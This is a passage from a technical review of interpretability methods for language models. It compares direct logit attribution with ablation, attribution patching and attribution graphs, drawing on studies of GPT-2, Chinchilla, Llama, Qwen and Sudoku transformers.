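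Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers make the model hedge its predictions, so that its loss is smaller when it is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, gave a more specific explanation of what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love" because the word is already in the text. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

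The head's weights support this explanation. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes that token one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When the researchers used a token's unembedding vector as the head's query, the best match was that same token for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

They then deleted everything in the head's behaviour that did not fit the description. The remaining behaviour reproduced 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's output probabilities. This figure needs some caution because similar deletions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although head 10.7 scored highest. Measured by the absolute change in loss on each token, the share for 10.7 was only 45%.

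Copy suppression explains why a head that is useful in general looks harmful on the Mary and John task. The name movers predict a name that is already in the text, so head 10.7 suppresses it, even though the name is correct here. The head's negative DLA score is accurate for these prompts, but it does not show that the head's function is to oppose correct answers. On web text, 10.7 reduces the model's average loss, mostly through its direct effect.

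It also explains part of the backup effect. If the name movers no longer predict Mary, the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues ablated name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. The main text describes an ablation of all three name movers, but the figure caption mentions only those in layer 9. This discrepancy doesn't affect the response of 10.7, which is in the same layer as 10.0 and can't receive its output, but it could change the response of 11.10 and therefore the percentage.

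Most of the remaining repair came from backup heads. These heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, whereas negative heads attend more. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend more to Mary and copy her name.

To find which part of the name movers' output controls this response, McDougall and colleagues then fed only some of the change caused by the ablation into the later heads' queries. Leaving out the part along Mary's unembedding vector made little difference to most backup heads. These heads therefore respond mainly to information in other directions, which a name mover's DLA score for Mary doesn't measure. Those directions also mattered for the negative heads, so suppression of the predicted name doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

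The negative heads also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 suppresses a token, head 11.10 suppresses it less, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. McDougall and colleagues attribute up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss to this one connection.

### Later work on the name circuit

Ahmad and colleagues repeated their stepwise experiment in GPT-2 small by gradually changing the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Ten of the later heads they examined could respond. In seven of them, the contribution to the answer rose roughly in proportion as the name movers' signal weakened, and no head's contribution reliably fell with the signal. The result suggests that the name movers constantly suppress the backup heads and that ablating the name movers removes this suppression. This fits the finding that backup heads attend less to names that the name movers are copying.

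Ahmad and colleagues also compared the weights of the name movers with those of the later heads. The better a later head's query weights matched the name movers' output, the more strongly it responded, with a rank correlation of 0.82. They found no such relationship for the key or value weights. The name movers thus seem to influence later heads mainly by changing where those heads attend, which is also how the S-inhibition heads influence the name movers.

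Head 11.10 is an exception that shows why studying a single connection can be misleading. Its response did not follow a straight line until the researchers controlled head 10.7 together with the name movers. The measured response then almost quadrupled, because 10.7 had been absorbing most of it. The evidence remains narrow, since it covers ten heads in one model. The number of heads that fit the pattern also depends on the choice of reference values, rising from seven to all ten with a different choice.

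*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looks for the circuit in six models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. It tests the effect of removing a small set of directions from the residual stream at the second mention of the subject, at the last position, or at both. A score of 1 means that the model always separates the right answer from the wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2 small, removing directions at the earlier position alone reduced the score to 0.52, while removing them at the last position alone left it at 0.83. In the other five models, removing them at one position left scores between 0.72 and 0.97, and only removing them at both brought the scores down to 0.55 or less. The earlier position therefore matters beyond GPT-2 small, but the newer models depend on it less.

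The number of heads in the circuit is less certain than the roles of the main ones. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines GPT-2 small and five models of the same design with different random seeds. The smallest circuits that met a strict performance threshold had two or three heads in those five models and four in GPT-2 small. Such minimal circuits can be much smaller than the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues listed, because Wang and colleagues also wanted to include redundant and opposing heads.

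The choice of prompts also matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores for circuits that an automated method found in GPT-2. These scores measure how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. A circuit found on prompts with one order of names scored 0.12 on prompts with that order and −0.25 on prompts with the other order. Because both scores are poor, the result is a reason for caution about automated searches, but it does not directly test the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand.

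### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla 70B

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the same approach to Chinchilla 70B, a model more than 500 times larger. They used exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, to study how the model turns its knowledge of the right answer into the right letter. This step is difficult for smaller models. Chinchilla 7B was right 32% of the time when scored on the text of the answers, but only 26% when scored on the letters, which is close to chance. Chinchilla 70B scored 65% on the text and 68% on the letters.

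The researchers used DLA to choose which components to study. For each attention head and MLP layer, they calculated its score for the correct letter and subtracted its average score across A, B, C and D. A component that raises all four letters' scores equally gets zero, so this selection leaves out whatever makes the model answer with a letter in the first place. They averaged the results over 128 prompts from six topics on which the model does well.

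Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP layers, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. The total excluded components with negative scores, so the selection would have missed any components like the negative name movers.

Lieberum and colleagues then measured the total effect of each of the 45 components. They replaced each component's output with its output from a question with a different correct letter, and recorded how much this raised that letter's logit relative to the other three. The total effects matched the direct effects only loosely.

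The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that later components may weaken predictions that are too confident. This is plausible because McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers suppress the top token in Chinchilla 7B. Other possible causes are the fixed normalization scale in the DLA calculation and the unnatural mixture of activations from two prompts.

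Head 18 of layer 24, by contrast, had a small direct effect and a large total effect. It attends from the last position to the text of the correct answer, and its output feeds into the queries of later "correct letter" heads, which attend to the matching letter and copy it. Like the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, head 18 helps mainly by directing the attention of the heads that write the answer.

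Lieberum and colleagues considered removing components with low total effects from their list, but the results were too inconsistent. Some components had a median total effect of zero but still mattered on certain prompts. When B was the correct answer, almost all 45 components had negative total effects, which the researchers could not explain. They suspected that backup behaviour distorts tests of single components.

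Inserting the outputs of all 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance, which is good evidence that the group carries the information about the correct letter. The result doesn't show that each component is necessary, and the group could omit the earlier components that worked out the answer.

### Which claims hold on other prompts

Lieberum and colleagues also studied how the correct letter heads recognise the right label. They found that three dimensions of each head's queries and keys were enough to preserve its performance on the original questions. They guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompts.

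Removing the introductory sentence or replacing the line breaks between answers made no significant difference. When random capital letters replaced A to D, patching the heads' attention in the reduced dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the model did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The dimensions therefore only partly encode an item's place in the list, and they depend on the particular labels.

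The broader description of the circuit held up better. On artificial questions that required only matching an option to a given word, Lieberum and colleagues found largely the same components in the same roles. So the evidence supports the claim that these heads find and copy the correct label when the options are A to D, but not that they implement a general method for choosing an item from any list.

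## Does ablation confirm the components that attribution selects?

Several studies from 2026 follow Lieberum and colleagues in selecting components by attribution and then intervening on them, mostly in newer models and with control groups. Intervening on the selected components usually has a larger effect than intervening on randomly chosen ones. This is stronger evidence for attribution if the experiments could have come out differently.

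### The circularity objection

Suppose a researcher ranks heads by how much they raise the logit for Paris, removes the highest-ranked head and finds that the logit falls. If the later components' outputs and the normalization scale stay fixed, the logit must fall by exactly the head's score, so the ablation only repeats the calculation that selected the head.

An ordinary ablation lets later components respond, so its result is not guaranteed. Erasure or backup could leave the logit almost unchanged, as happened with answer-copying heads in the smaller Pythia models. A lower logit shows that later computation did not make up for the loss. But it doesn't show that the head does a particular job, such as finding a fact in the prompt, because ablating a head that promotes Paris in some other way could also lower the logit.

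### Heads that retrieve an answer from a long text

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) tried to answer this objection in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They used NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and asks a question that can't be answered by matching words. For example, the sentence might place Yuki near the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to France.

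Their method, LOCOS, splits a head's contribution to the answer's logit by source token. It adds up the contributions from the relevant sentence and subtracts the average contribution of a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. In an invented example, the sentence's 12 tokens contribute 4.7 points and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, or 0.23 for every 12 tokens. The LOCOS score is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. Ordinary DLA would give the head all 63 points (before dividing by ρ, which LOCOS leaves out), although more than nine tenths come from irrelevant text.

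To ablate a head, Gema and colleagues replaced its query with an average one. The head then spreads its attention almost evenly over the text, whatever the text contains. They measured the effect with ROUGE-L, which scores the model's answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the correct answer in the same order.

On 800 new questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 without ablation. Ablating the top five LOCOS heads lowered the score to 0.321, and ablating the top 50 lowered it to 0.000. An older method selects heads that attend to the token the model then outputs. Ablating its top 50 heads lowered the score to 0.292, while ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads also brought the score close to zero in four of the other five models, which come from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. In the fifth, Qwen3-32B, the score fell to 0.077.

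### How far the control answers the objection

Gema and colleagues tested whether it matters where in the text a head's output comes from. They ablated the 50 heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which they describe as contributing just as much to the answer's logit, but mainly from irrelevant positions. This did no more damage than ablating random heads, which suggests that the earlier results don't only reflect the removal of output that favours the answer.

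This comparison would be convincing if the two groups lost equal amounts of answer-promoting output, but there is reason to doubt that they did. The ablation changes only where a head attends. Spreading attention evenly over a 3,000-token text puts only 0.4% of it on a 12-token sentence, so a head that relied on that sentence loses nearly all of its input from it. A head that relied on the rest of the text still gets more than 99% of its input from there and may produce much the same output as before.

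The negative scores are also ambiguous, because a head can get one either by promoting the answer mostly from irrelevant text or by reading the relevant sentence and lowering the answer's logit. Removing the second kind of head should not hurt retrieval, whether or not the objection is right. The scores also have a long tail only on the positive side, so it is doubtful that the two groups are equally strong.

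Measuring text overlap instead of the logit makes ablation a somewhat more independent test of the attribution scores. A small drop in the answer's logit leaves the text unchanged as long as the answer still has the highest logit, so removing a high-scoring head doesn't automatically reduce the overlap. But removing the 50 heads that directly add the most to the answer's logit could easily push it below another token's, and the overlap would then fall.

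Better evidence comes from tasks that were not used to select the heads. When Gema and colleagues ablated the same 50 heads in Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where the model must combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where it must track an object as people carry it between rooms. Performance on simple arithmetic and questions about well-known facts was largely unaffected, so the ablation had not damaged the model's general ability to give answers.

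The result is less consistent in other models. Across six models and two tasks, ablating the LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of the twelve combinations. On MuSiQue, ablating the heads chosen by the older method did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo. The evidence therefore supports the claim that LOCOS finds groups of heads that retrieval depends on, most clearly in the Qwen3 family. The control with negative scores adds less support than Gema and colleagues suggest.

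### Experiments that measure logits

The objection is stronger when the attribution and the ablation use the same logits. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles. Its vocabulary has a token for each of the 729 possible moves (placing one digit in one cell), so DLA gives every head a score for every move.

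After the model has read a puzzle's clues, some heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one group of rows, columns or boxes. As measured by DLA, such a head lowers the logits for placing a digit in a column that already contains it, and raises them if the digit is missing. So each of these heads seems to enforce the rules in its own part of the grid.

To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three heads, one head at a time, with their averages over 1,280 puzzles. Replacing the output of head 6 in layer 4, which attends to columns 4 to 6, raised the logits of illegal moves in those columns by an average of 1.426 and lowered them by 0.170 in a comparison region of the same type. The changes were +1.690 and −0.216 for a head that attends to rows 7 to 9, and +0.937 and −0.108 for one that attends to the central box. Each change is the ablated value minus the original, so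 the total effect of head 6 on illegal moves in its own columns has the opposite sign, −1.426.

These results show that the heads suppress illegal moves even when later layers can respond to the ablation, which DLA alone could not establish for layers 4 to 6 of an eight-layer model. The comparison region shows that the suppression is local, but this doesn't answer the circularity objection, since DLA had already indicated that the heads suppress moves mainly in their own regions. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model needs any of these heads to play correctly. A rise of 1.4 in the logits of illegal moves doesn't change the model's top move if the best legal move still has a much higher logit, and in another experiment on the same model the top move had an average logit of 16.8.

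Li and colleagues tested removal and replacement together, using their two conditions with different proportions of the symbols B and C. They ranked all 384 heads of Pythia-410M by how much each head's score differed between the conditions and kept the top half. They tested these heads one at a time, then searched for a set of up to 12 that worked well together.

Two interventions guided the search. Zero ablation tested how much of the difference in answer preference between the conditions disappeared without the heads. Mean patching replaced the heads' outputs with their averages from the opposite condition and tested whether the model's preference shifted by the right amount. Ablating the selected sets of 1 to 12 heads removed between 65.5 and 91.6% of the difference, depending on the order of the symbols. Ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed 2.0 to 6.9%.

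The random heads match the selected ones in layer and number, but not in how much they write along the readout direction, so circularity remains a concern. The result is informative mainly because later computation compensated for so little of the ablation, unlike in the Pythia model of the same size that Gupta and colleagues tested. However, any compensation that was equal in both conditions would cancel out in Li and colleagues' measurements.

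Li and colleagues also tested the model on a task with correct answers. Each prompt contained sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and the task was to determine whether more of them supported one state than the other. They ablated eight heads selected using only symbolic prompts with the answers "yes" and "no". Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated matched random heads.

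This is better evidence, because the reports share almost nothing with the strings of symbols and the right answer flips when the question is reversed. But the answers are still "yes" and "no", the same tokens Li and colleagues used to select the heads. Ablating a control group of heads that write equally strongly along the yes–no direction would show how much of the 8.2 points depends on the selected heads' use of evidence.

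### Ranking by attribution compared with ranking by patching

Li and colleagues also selected the same number of heads by attribution alone. In the table, the first number in each pair measures how completely ablation removed the difference between the conditions, and the second measures how closely patching reproduced it. A perfect result is 1, and 0 means no improvement over leaving the heads unchanged. The second number for the random heads covers only one direction of patching.

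| Order of symbols | Number of heads | Attribution alone | Joint search | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B before C | 1 | 0.92 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.97 | 0.02 / 0.05 |
| C before B | 12 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.76 | 0.04 / 0.08 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Shuffled | about 7 | 0.90 / 0.72 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.07 / 0.06 |

Removing the heads selected by attribution alone had slightly more effect than removing those selected by the joint search. But the joint search was better at finding heads that could transfer the opposite condition's preference into the model. A researcher who ran only ablations would have concluded that the search added nothing.

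Attribution also compared well with a ranking based on patching one head at a time. On the sum of the two scores, the sets chosen by attribution did better for every order of the symbols, by 0.015 to 0.091. This does not show that attribution is better in general, because the patching method chose only from heads that attribution had already shortlisted. It also ranked them by one direction of patching, while the combined score includes ablation and patching in the other direction. The comparison left out the half of the heads with the lowest attribution contrasts, so it could have missed a head that affects the output only through other heads.

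The two kinds of ranking can also disagree on individual heads. Gema and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B without a usable version of the relevant sentence, inserted head outputs from a normal run one at a time, and measured how far the answer recovered. Of the ten heads with the largest effects, only two in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B also had top-ten LOCOS scores. They conclude that the LOCOS heads matter as a group, but not necessarily individually.

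In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS also gave high scores to several heads in the first layer that had little effect when patched. Gema and colleagues suggest that later layers may cancel these heads' contributions, or that other heads may do the same job. Janiak and colleagues found a similar cancellation for L0H2, where later heads erased most of its output. Ablating the top heads together can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't reveal which of them caused the damage.

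LOCOS combines a head's attention with what the head writes. Gema and colleagues also tested a version that used attention alone. LOCOS did better in two models, where ablating 50 heads left ROUGE-L scores of 0.000 (Qwen3-8B) and 0.077 (Qwen3-32B), compared with 0.148 and 0.346 for attention alone. The two versions performed similarly in two other models. In Gemma-3-27B, attention alone did better, leaving a score of 0.118 with 20 heads ablated, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Including what a head writes therefore improves the selection in some models but not all.

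### Predicting effects from directions alone

Some attribution measures use only the direction in which a component writes, not how strongly it is active on a given prompt. Kniazev and Fijalkow applied one to 91 neurons in the last MLP layer of their Sudoku model, each of which becomes active when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. They multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, including the final normalization scale, and found an average boost of 3.00 to the logits of all nine digits in that cell. A logit difference between two of these digits would not show the boost, because it applies to both.

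They then took 1,000 boards with two such cells and ablated the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the correct digit in the other cell rose by 0.66. This confirms that the neurons promote the correct digit in their own cell and not in the other. The drop of 11.4 is probably larger than the projected 3.00 because the projection gives the boost per unit of activation. A neuron with an activation of 3.8 would contribute 11.4 points, and the researchers had selected neurons whose average activation was at least 3.0 higher when one digit remained.

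Noël (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare directions with ablation effects on a larger scale in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that approximates the residual stream at one layer as a weighted sum of learned directions, most of which have zero weight for any given token. Each direction belongs to a latent, and its weight is the latent's activation. A latent isn't a component in the sense used so far, because several heads and MLP layers may have written the part of the stream it describes.

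To ablate a latent, Noël subtracted its activation times its direction from the stream and ran the later layers on the result. Noël measured the effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered next-token probabilities. This is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart, but it can't show whether the latent raised or lowered the right answer's probability.

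Noël scored each latent's alignment with the unembedding by how unevenly its direction changes the logits across the vocabulary. In the toy model, with Paris and Rome as the only tokens, the direction (1, 2, 0) adds 4 to both logits before scaling, so its alignment is zero. The direction (1, 0, 0) adds 2 to the Paris logit and nothing to the Rome logit, so its alignment is above zero. Unlike DLA, this measure doesn't require choosing a particular answer.

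Noël then compared the two orderings of latents by their rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For 1,500 latents from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between alignment and divergence, with divergence divided by the size of the vector removed, was 0.328. Alignment therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in rank (0.328² ≈ 0.11). When Noël recorded only whether the ablation changed the model's top token, the correlation was 0.100, but such changes were rare, which alone would weaken the correlation.

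Noël found that direct effects correlated more strongly with ablation effects in earlier layers than in later ones. The correlations were 0.358 at layer 5 and 0.339 at layer 12, but 0.031 at layer 19 and 0.145 at layer 24. Direct effects should predict ablation effects best near the end of the network, where few later layers can respond, and layer 24 has only one block after it. Each correlation comes from 300 latents, enough to distinguish the two earlier layers from the two later ones. Noël ruled out too little variation in the deep layers' values as the cause, but did not explain the pattern.

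These correlations are weak evidence against DLA itself. The alignment measure weights every token in the vocabulary equally, whereas the divergence depends mostly on tokens that are likely in the context. A latent that mainly changes the logits of very unlikely tokens could therefore have high alignment and almost no effect when ablated. The measurements are also noisy. In one analysis by Noël, differences between the tokens at which the same latent was ablated accounted for 67.4% of the variation in effects, and differences between latents for 16.9%. The study does show that a latent's direction alone poorly predicts the effect of ablating it.

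### Heads that detect a conflict and heads that resolve it

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, show why a researcher might prefer attribution to patching for selecting components, even though patching measures total effects and there is enough computing power for it. They had models infer an unknown arithmetic operator from a few worked examples, then changed one example so that it followed a different operator. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points across their tasks and models, even though the correct examples were always in the majority.

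Jiao and colleagues used attribution to measure how much each head favoured the correct operator over the wrong one, and how much this preference shrank when one example in the prompt was wrong. The heads whose preference shrank most, which they call susceptible heads, were mostly in late layers. The table shows the relative improvement in performance, in percent, when they ablated these heads on prompts with a wrong example.

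| Model | 5 heads | 8 heads | 10 heads | 10 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.33 ± 1.48 | 8.41 ± 1.18 | 8.21 ± 1.50 | −4.67 ± 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.58 ± 0.90 | 1.94 ± 0.87 | 1.94 ± 0.87 | −4.24 ± 1.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.93 ± 1.46 | 4.34 ± 1.42 | 1.33 ± 1.50 | −4.38 ± 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.30 ± 1.43 | 2.00 ± 1.41 | 1.38 ± 1.49 | −4.92 ± 0.53 |

The improvement is large only in the smallest model. In the two Llama models, most gains are smaller than their margins of uncertainty. But removing random heads made performance worse, so the selected heads differ from an average head.

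The circularity objection is weaker here because the score measures the change in a head's preference, so a high score does not guarantee that ablating the head will improve the result. Suppose a head favours the correct operator by 3 points when all the examples agree and by 1 point when one is wrong. Its susceptibility score is 2, but removing it in the second case would directly reduce the correct operator's advantage by 1 point.

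The argument for attribution is that it can distinguish between heads that patching would flag together. In the same experiment, a researcher could run the model on the prompt with the wrong example and restore one head's output at a time from the run in which all the examples agreed. Restoring an early head that passes on information about the wrong example could keep the conflict from reaching later layers, and restoring a late head that writes the wrong operator could correct the answer directly. Patching would therefore flag both heads, although the early one detects the conflict and the late one helps to resolve it. DLA would pick out only the late head, which is the one a researcher needs to find where the model commits to the wrong answer.

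Patching is right to flag the early heads if they cause the error, and results from Jiao and colleagues suggest that they do. They separately identified "vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, which attend strongly to one example and change their output sharply when that example is wrong. Ablating eight of these heads improved Llama-3.2-3B by 11.12%, compared with 4.34% for eight susceptible heads. In Qwen3-4B, ablating vulnerability heads also lowered the susceptibility scores of late heads, such as head 29 of layer 30, more than ablating random heads did. At least part of what attribution measured in the late heads therefore came from earlier ones.

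Attribution produces a shorter list because it leaves out indirect effects, so the missing heads may still be important. This makes it useful for finding the heads that write the wrong answer, but risky for deciding which heads to change. Even a late head with a high score may be working normally on bad input.

Path patching can separate these roles. A researcher could restore an early head's output only in the input to head 29 of layer 30 and check whether that head favours the correct operator again. Restoring the early head's output only in the final residual stream would measure its direct contribution. If the first change corrects the answer and the second has little effect, the early head acts by changing the late head's input. If the late head still favours the wrong operator when all its inputs come from the run without a conflict, the problem is in the late head itself.

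## Attribution methods that follow effects through later layers

Path patching needs a separate set of runs for each pair of heads, and even patching one component at a time is slow in a large model. Several methods instead estimate effects through later layers from two or three passes, by replacing those layers' real responses with simpler ones.

### DLA as a gradient

The gradient of the logit difference with respect to a component's output gives the rate at which the logit difference changes with each entry of that output. A backward pass computes this gradient by starting at the logits and working back through the layers. A researcher can block the pass at chosen points to treat the values there as constants.

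Suppose the researcher blocks it at every later attention and MLP layer and holds the normalization scale ρ constant. The only route left from the component's output c to the logit difference is the direct one, so the gradient is the readout direction divided by ρ. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, describe the scaled readout direction in the same way. This gives:

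DLA score = c · g(direct), where g(direct) = r/ρ

Attribution patching lets the gradient pass through the later layers as well. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it as a fast approximation to activation patching. If c′ is the component's output on a second prompt, the formula is:

Estimated total effect = (c − c′) · g(full)

Here g(full) is the gradient in the original run, with no later layer held fixed. Nanda mostly works in the opposite direction, inserting values from a "clean" run into a "corrupted" one and taking the gradient in the corrupted run.

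The two formulas give different answers for the toy component that drives a later head. The component writes (0, 0, 3), the readout direction is (2, −1, 0) and ρ is 3. The later head reads the third entry and contributes 3 points. If its contribution is proportional to that entry, each unit adds 1 point. The direct gradient is (0.67, −0.33, 0), and including the path through the later head makes it (0.67, −0.33, 1). The DLA score is 0. With c′ set to zero, attribution patching gives 3, which is the component's total effect.

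Unlike DLA scores, these estimates don't add up to the logit difference. The later head also gets an estimate of 3, because removing it would lower the logit difference by the same 3 points. Adding the two estimates would count those points twice.

The main advantage is speed. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give the estimates for every component. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so Nanda estimates that the method reduces the compute by a factor of 30,000.

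### Where the linear estimate fails

A gradient describes the response to a very small change, but a patch can make a large one. When ρ is frozen, the direct part of the estimate is still exact because the direct effect is linear, so any error comes from the indirect part.

Attention is a common source of such errors. Nanda points out that if everything else stays fixed, the softmax that sets an attention weight becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the later head contributes 3 points times its attention weight on one token, and the driver raises the attention score for that token from −1 to 5. The weight rises from 0.27 to 0.99, so removing the driver costs 2.17 points. The linear estimates are:

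| Where the gradient is taken | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Original run (score 5) | 0.12 |
| Altered run (score −1) | 3.54 |
| Average over five points in between | 2.19 |
| Actual effect | 2.17 |

In the original run, the attention weight is almost at its maximum, so a small change in the score barely affects it and the estimate misses nearly the whole effect. In the altered run, the weight changes steeply with the score, so the estimate is too high. Averaging the gradient over several points, as the older method of integrated gradients does, corrects most of the error but needs more passes. Nanda considers overestimates less harmful than underestimates, since a researcher can rule out an overestimated component by actually patching it but may never check one that seemed unimportant.

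Normalization can also make the gradient's prediction inaccurate. If a patch changes the stream along its own direction, the scale changes in proportion, so the gradient in that direction is zero. In the toy model, replacing the whole final stream (5, 1, 1) with (1, 5, 1) lowers the logit difference from 3 to −1, a drop of 4, but the full gradient predicts a drop of only 2.22. Treating ρ as a constant gives exactly 4, because the two streams have the same length. Nanda suggests this as a possible fix, but it may not help much in practice, since Baroni and colleagues found no measurable improvement in attribution patching after removing LayerNorm from GPT-2.

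Nanda tested the method on GPT-2 small with prompts about Mary and John. The estimates were close to real patching results for head outputs, queries, keys, values, attention weights and most whole layers, and recovered the broad outline of the known circuit. They were poor for the full residual stream and the first MLP layer. That layer seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, and there is little reason to expect a straight line between two words' embeddings to be meaningful.

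Self-repair can also make the estimate differ from the real effect. Nanda argues that backup heads respond nonlinearly, so a linear estimate can flag a redundant head even if the model would fully compensate for its loss. This is useful when searching for a circuit, but it depends on how the later heads respond. If they respond in proportion to the missing signal, as Ahmad and colleagues found for several heads in the same model, the gradient already includes the compensation and the estimate shrinks with the total effect.

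### A comparison with full patching in Llama-3.1-70B

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, September 2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. The task was to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. To test whether the heads that most resemble human brain activity are also the ones that matter for the answer, the researchers needed a score for each of the model's 5,120 heads.

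They started from prompts whose pattern they had scrambled. For each head, they took the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to the head's output at the last position. They then multiplied this gradient by the difference between the head's average output on intact prompts and its output on the scrambled prompt. Full patching instead inserts the average output and runs the rest of the model.

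The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a rank correlation of only 0.60. The two sets shared 19 of their 20 highest-scoring heads (95%), 90% of their top 50, and 91% of their top 150.

These figures are compatible because they give different weight to the heads with small effects. Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few heads with large effects, while rank correlation counts a swap between two negligible heads as much as a swap between two important ones. Suppose ten heads have true effects of 10, 5, and 0.8 down to 0.1 in steps of 0.1. An estimate that matches the first two exactly but reverses the order of the other eight has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and a rank correlation of −0.02.

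Attribution patching therefore worked well for choosing a shortlist of heads on this task, but poorly for ranking all of them. Pinier and colleagues give the same warning and add that results from one model don't establish how accurate the method is in others. Their scores also cover only head outputs at the last position, and the estimate could be less accurate at earlier positions, where heads affect the answer only indirectly.

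The researchers then removed heads in order of their scores. Across 17 models, removing the top 12.5% lowered accuracy by about 43 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. They ranked the heads on open-ended questions and tested them on multiple-choice ones, so the result doesn't depend on reusing the same prompts. They did not match the random heads to the selected ones by layer, so part of the gap could reflect which layers the selected heads are in.

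### Attribution graphs

Attribution patching gives each component one number, which doesn't show the route its effect takes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw these routes as a graph of learned features instead of whole heads and layers.

Researchers trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers. Like the latents of a sparse autoencoder, most of its features are inactive on any given token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. When the researchers substituted their largest transcoder for the MLP layers of an 18-layer model, the top prediction stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the model gets right without being very confident.

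Since 50% is too low to explain individual answers, they build a corrected version for each prompt. It adds back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as separate "error nodes", and freezes the attention patterns and normalization scales at their values in the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. Between one feature and the next, everything is now linear, so the researchers can compute the edge from feature s to feature t as:

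Edge = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight is the gradient of t's input with respect to s's activation, with the other MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the scales held constant. The same formula gives the weight of an edge from a feature to a logit. This edge covers more than a DLA score because it also includes the feature's effect through later attention heads, with their attention patterns fixed.

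For one of the prompts, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model's completion is "DAG". In the graph, features for "Analytics" act mainly through a chain of later features that promote an A in the right position, then "DA", then "DAG". A list of direct contributions would give most of the credit to the last features in this chain.

To measure influence over all routes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. With these numbers in a matrix A, the influence matrix is:

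B = A + A² + A³ + …

A covers single steps, A² covers two-step routes, and so on. Suppose a logit receives 25% of its input from feature F and 75% from feature G, and G receives 80% of its own input from F. The influence of F on the logit is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.85.

Influence does not estimate the total effect, because taking absolute values removes the signs. If F lowered the logit directly and raised it through G, its influence would still be 0.85, even though the two effects might cancel. Similarly, if a feature causes a later feature to erase what it wrote, the first feature's influence counts both the writing and the erasure.

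### What the graphs leave out

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information a head moves but not why the head attends where it does. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to features on the tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graphs are essentially useless.

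In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads influence where the name mover heads attend. A graph with frozen attention would also omit this effect, but attribution patching would include an estimate of it.

The graphs also show only features that are active in the original run. They omit backup features that switch on when another feature is removed, and features that matter because something else keeps them switched off.

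### Checking a graph by changing features

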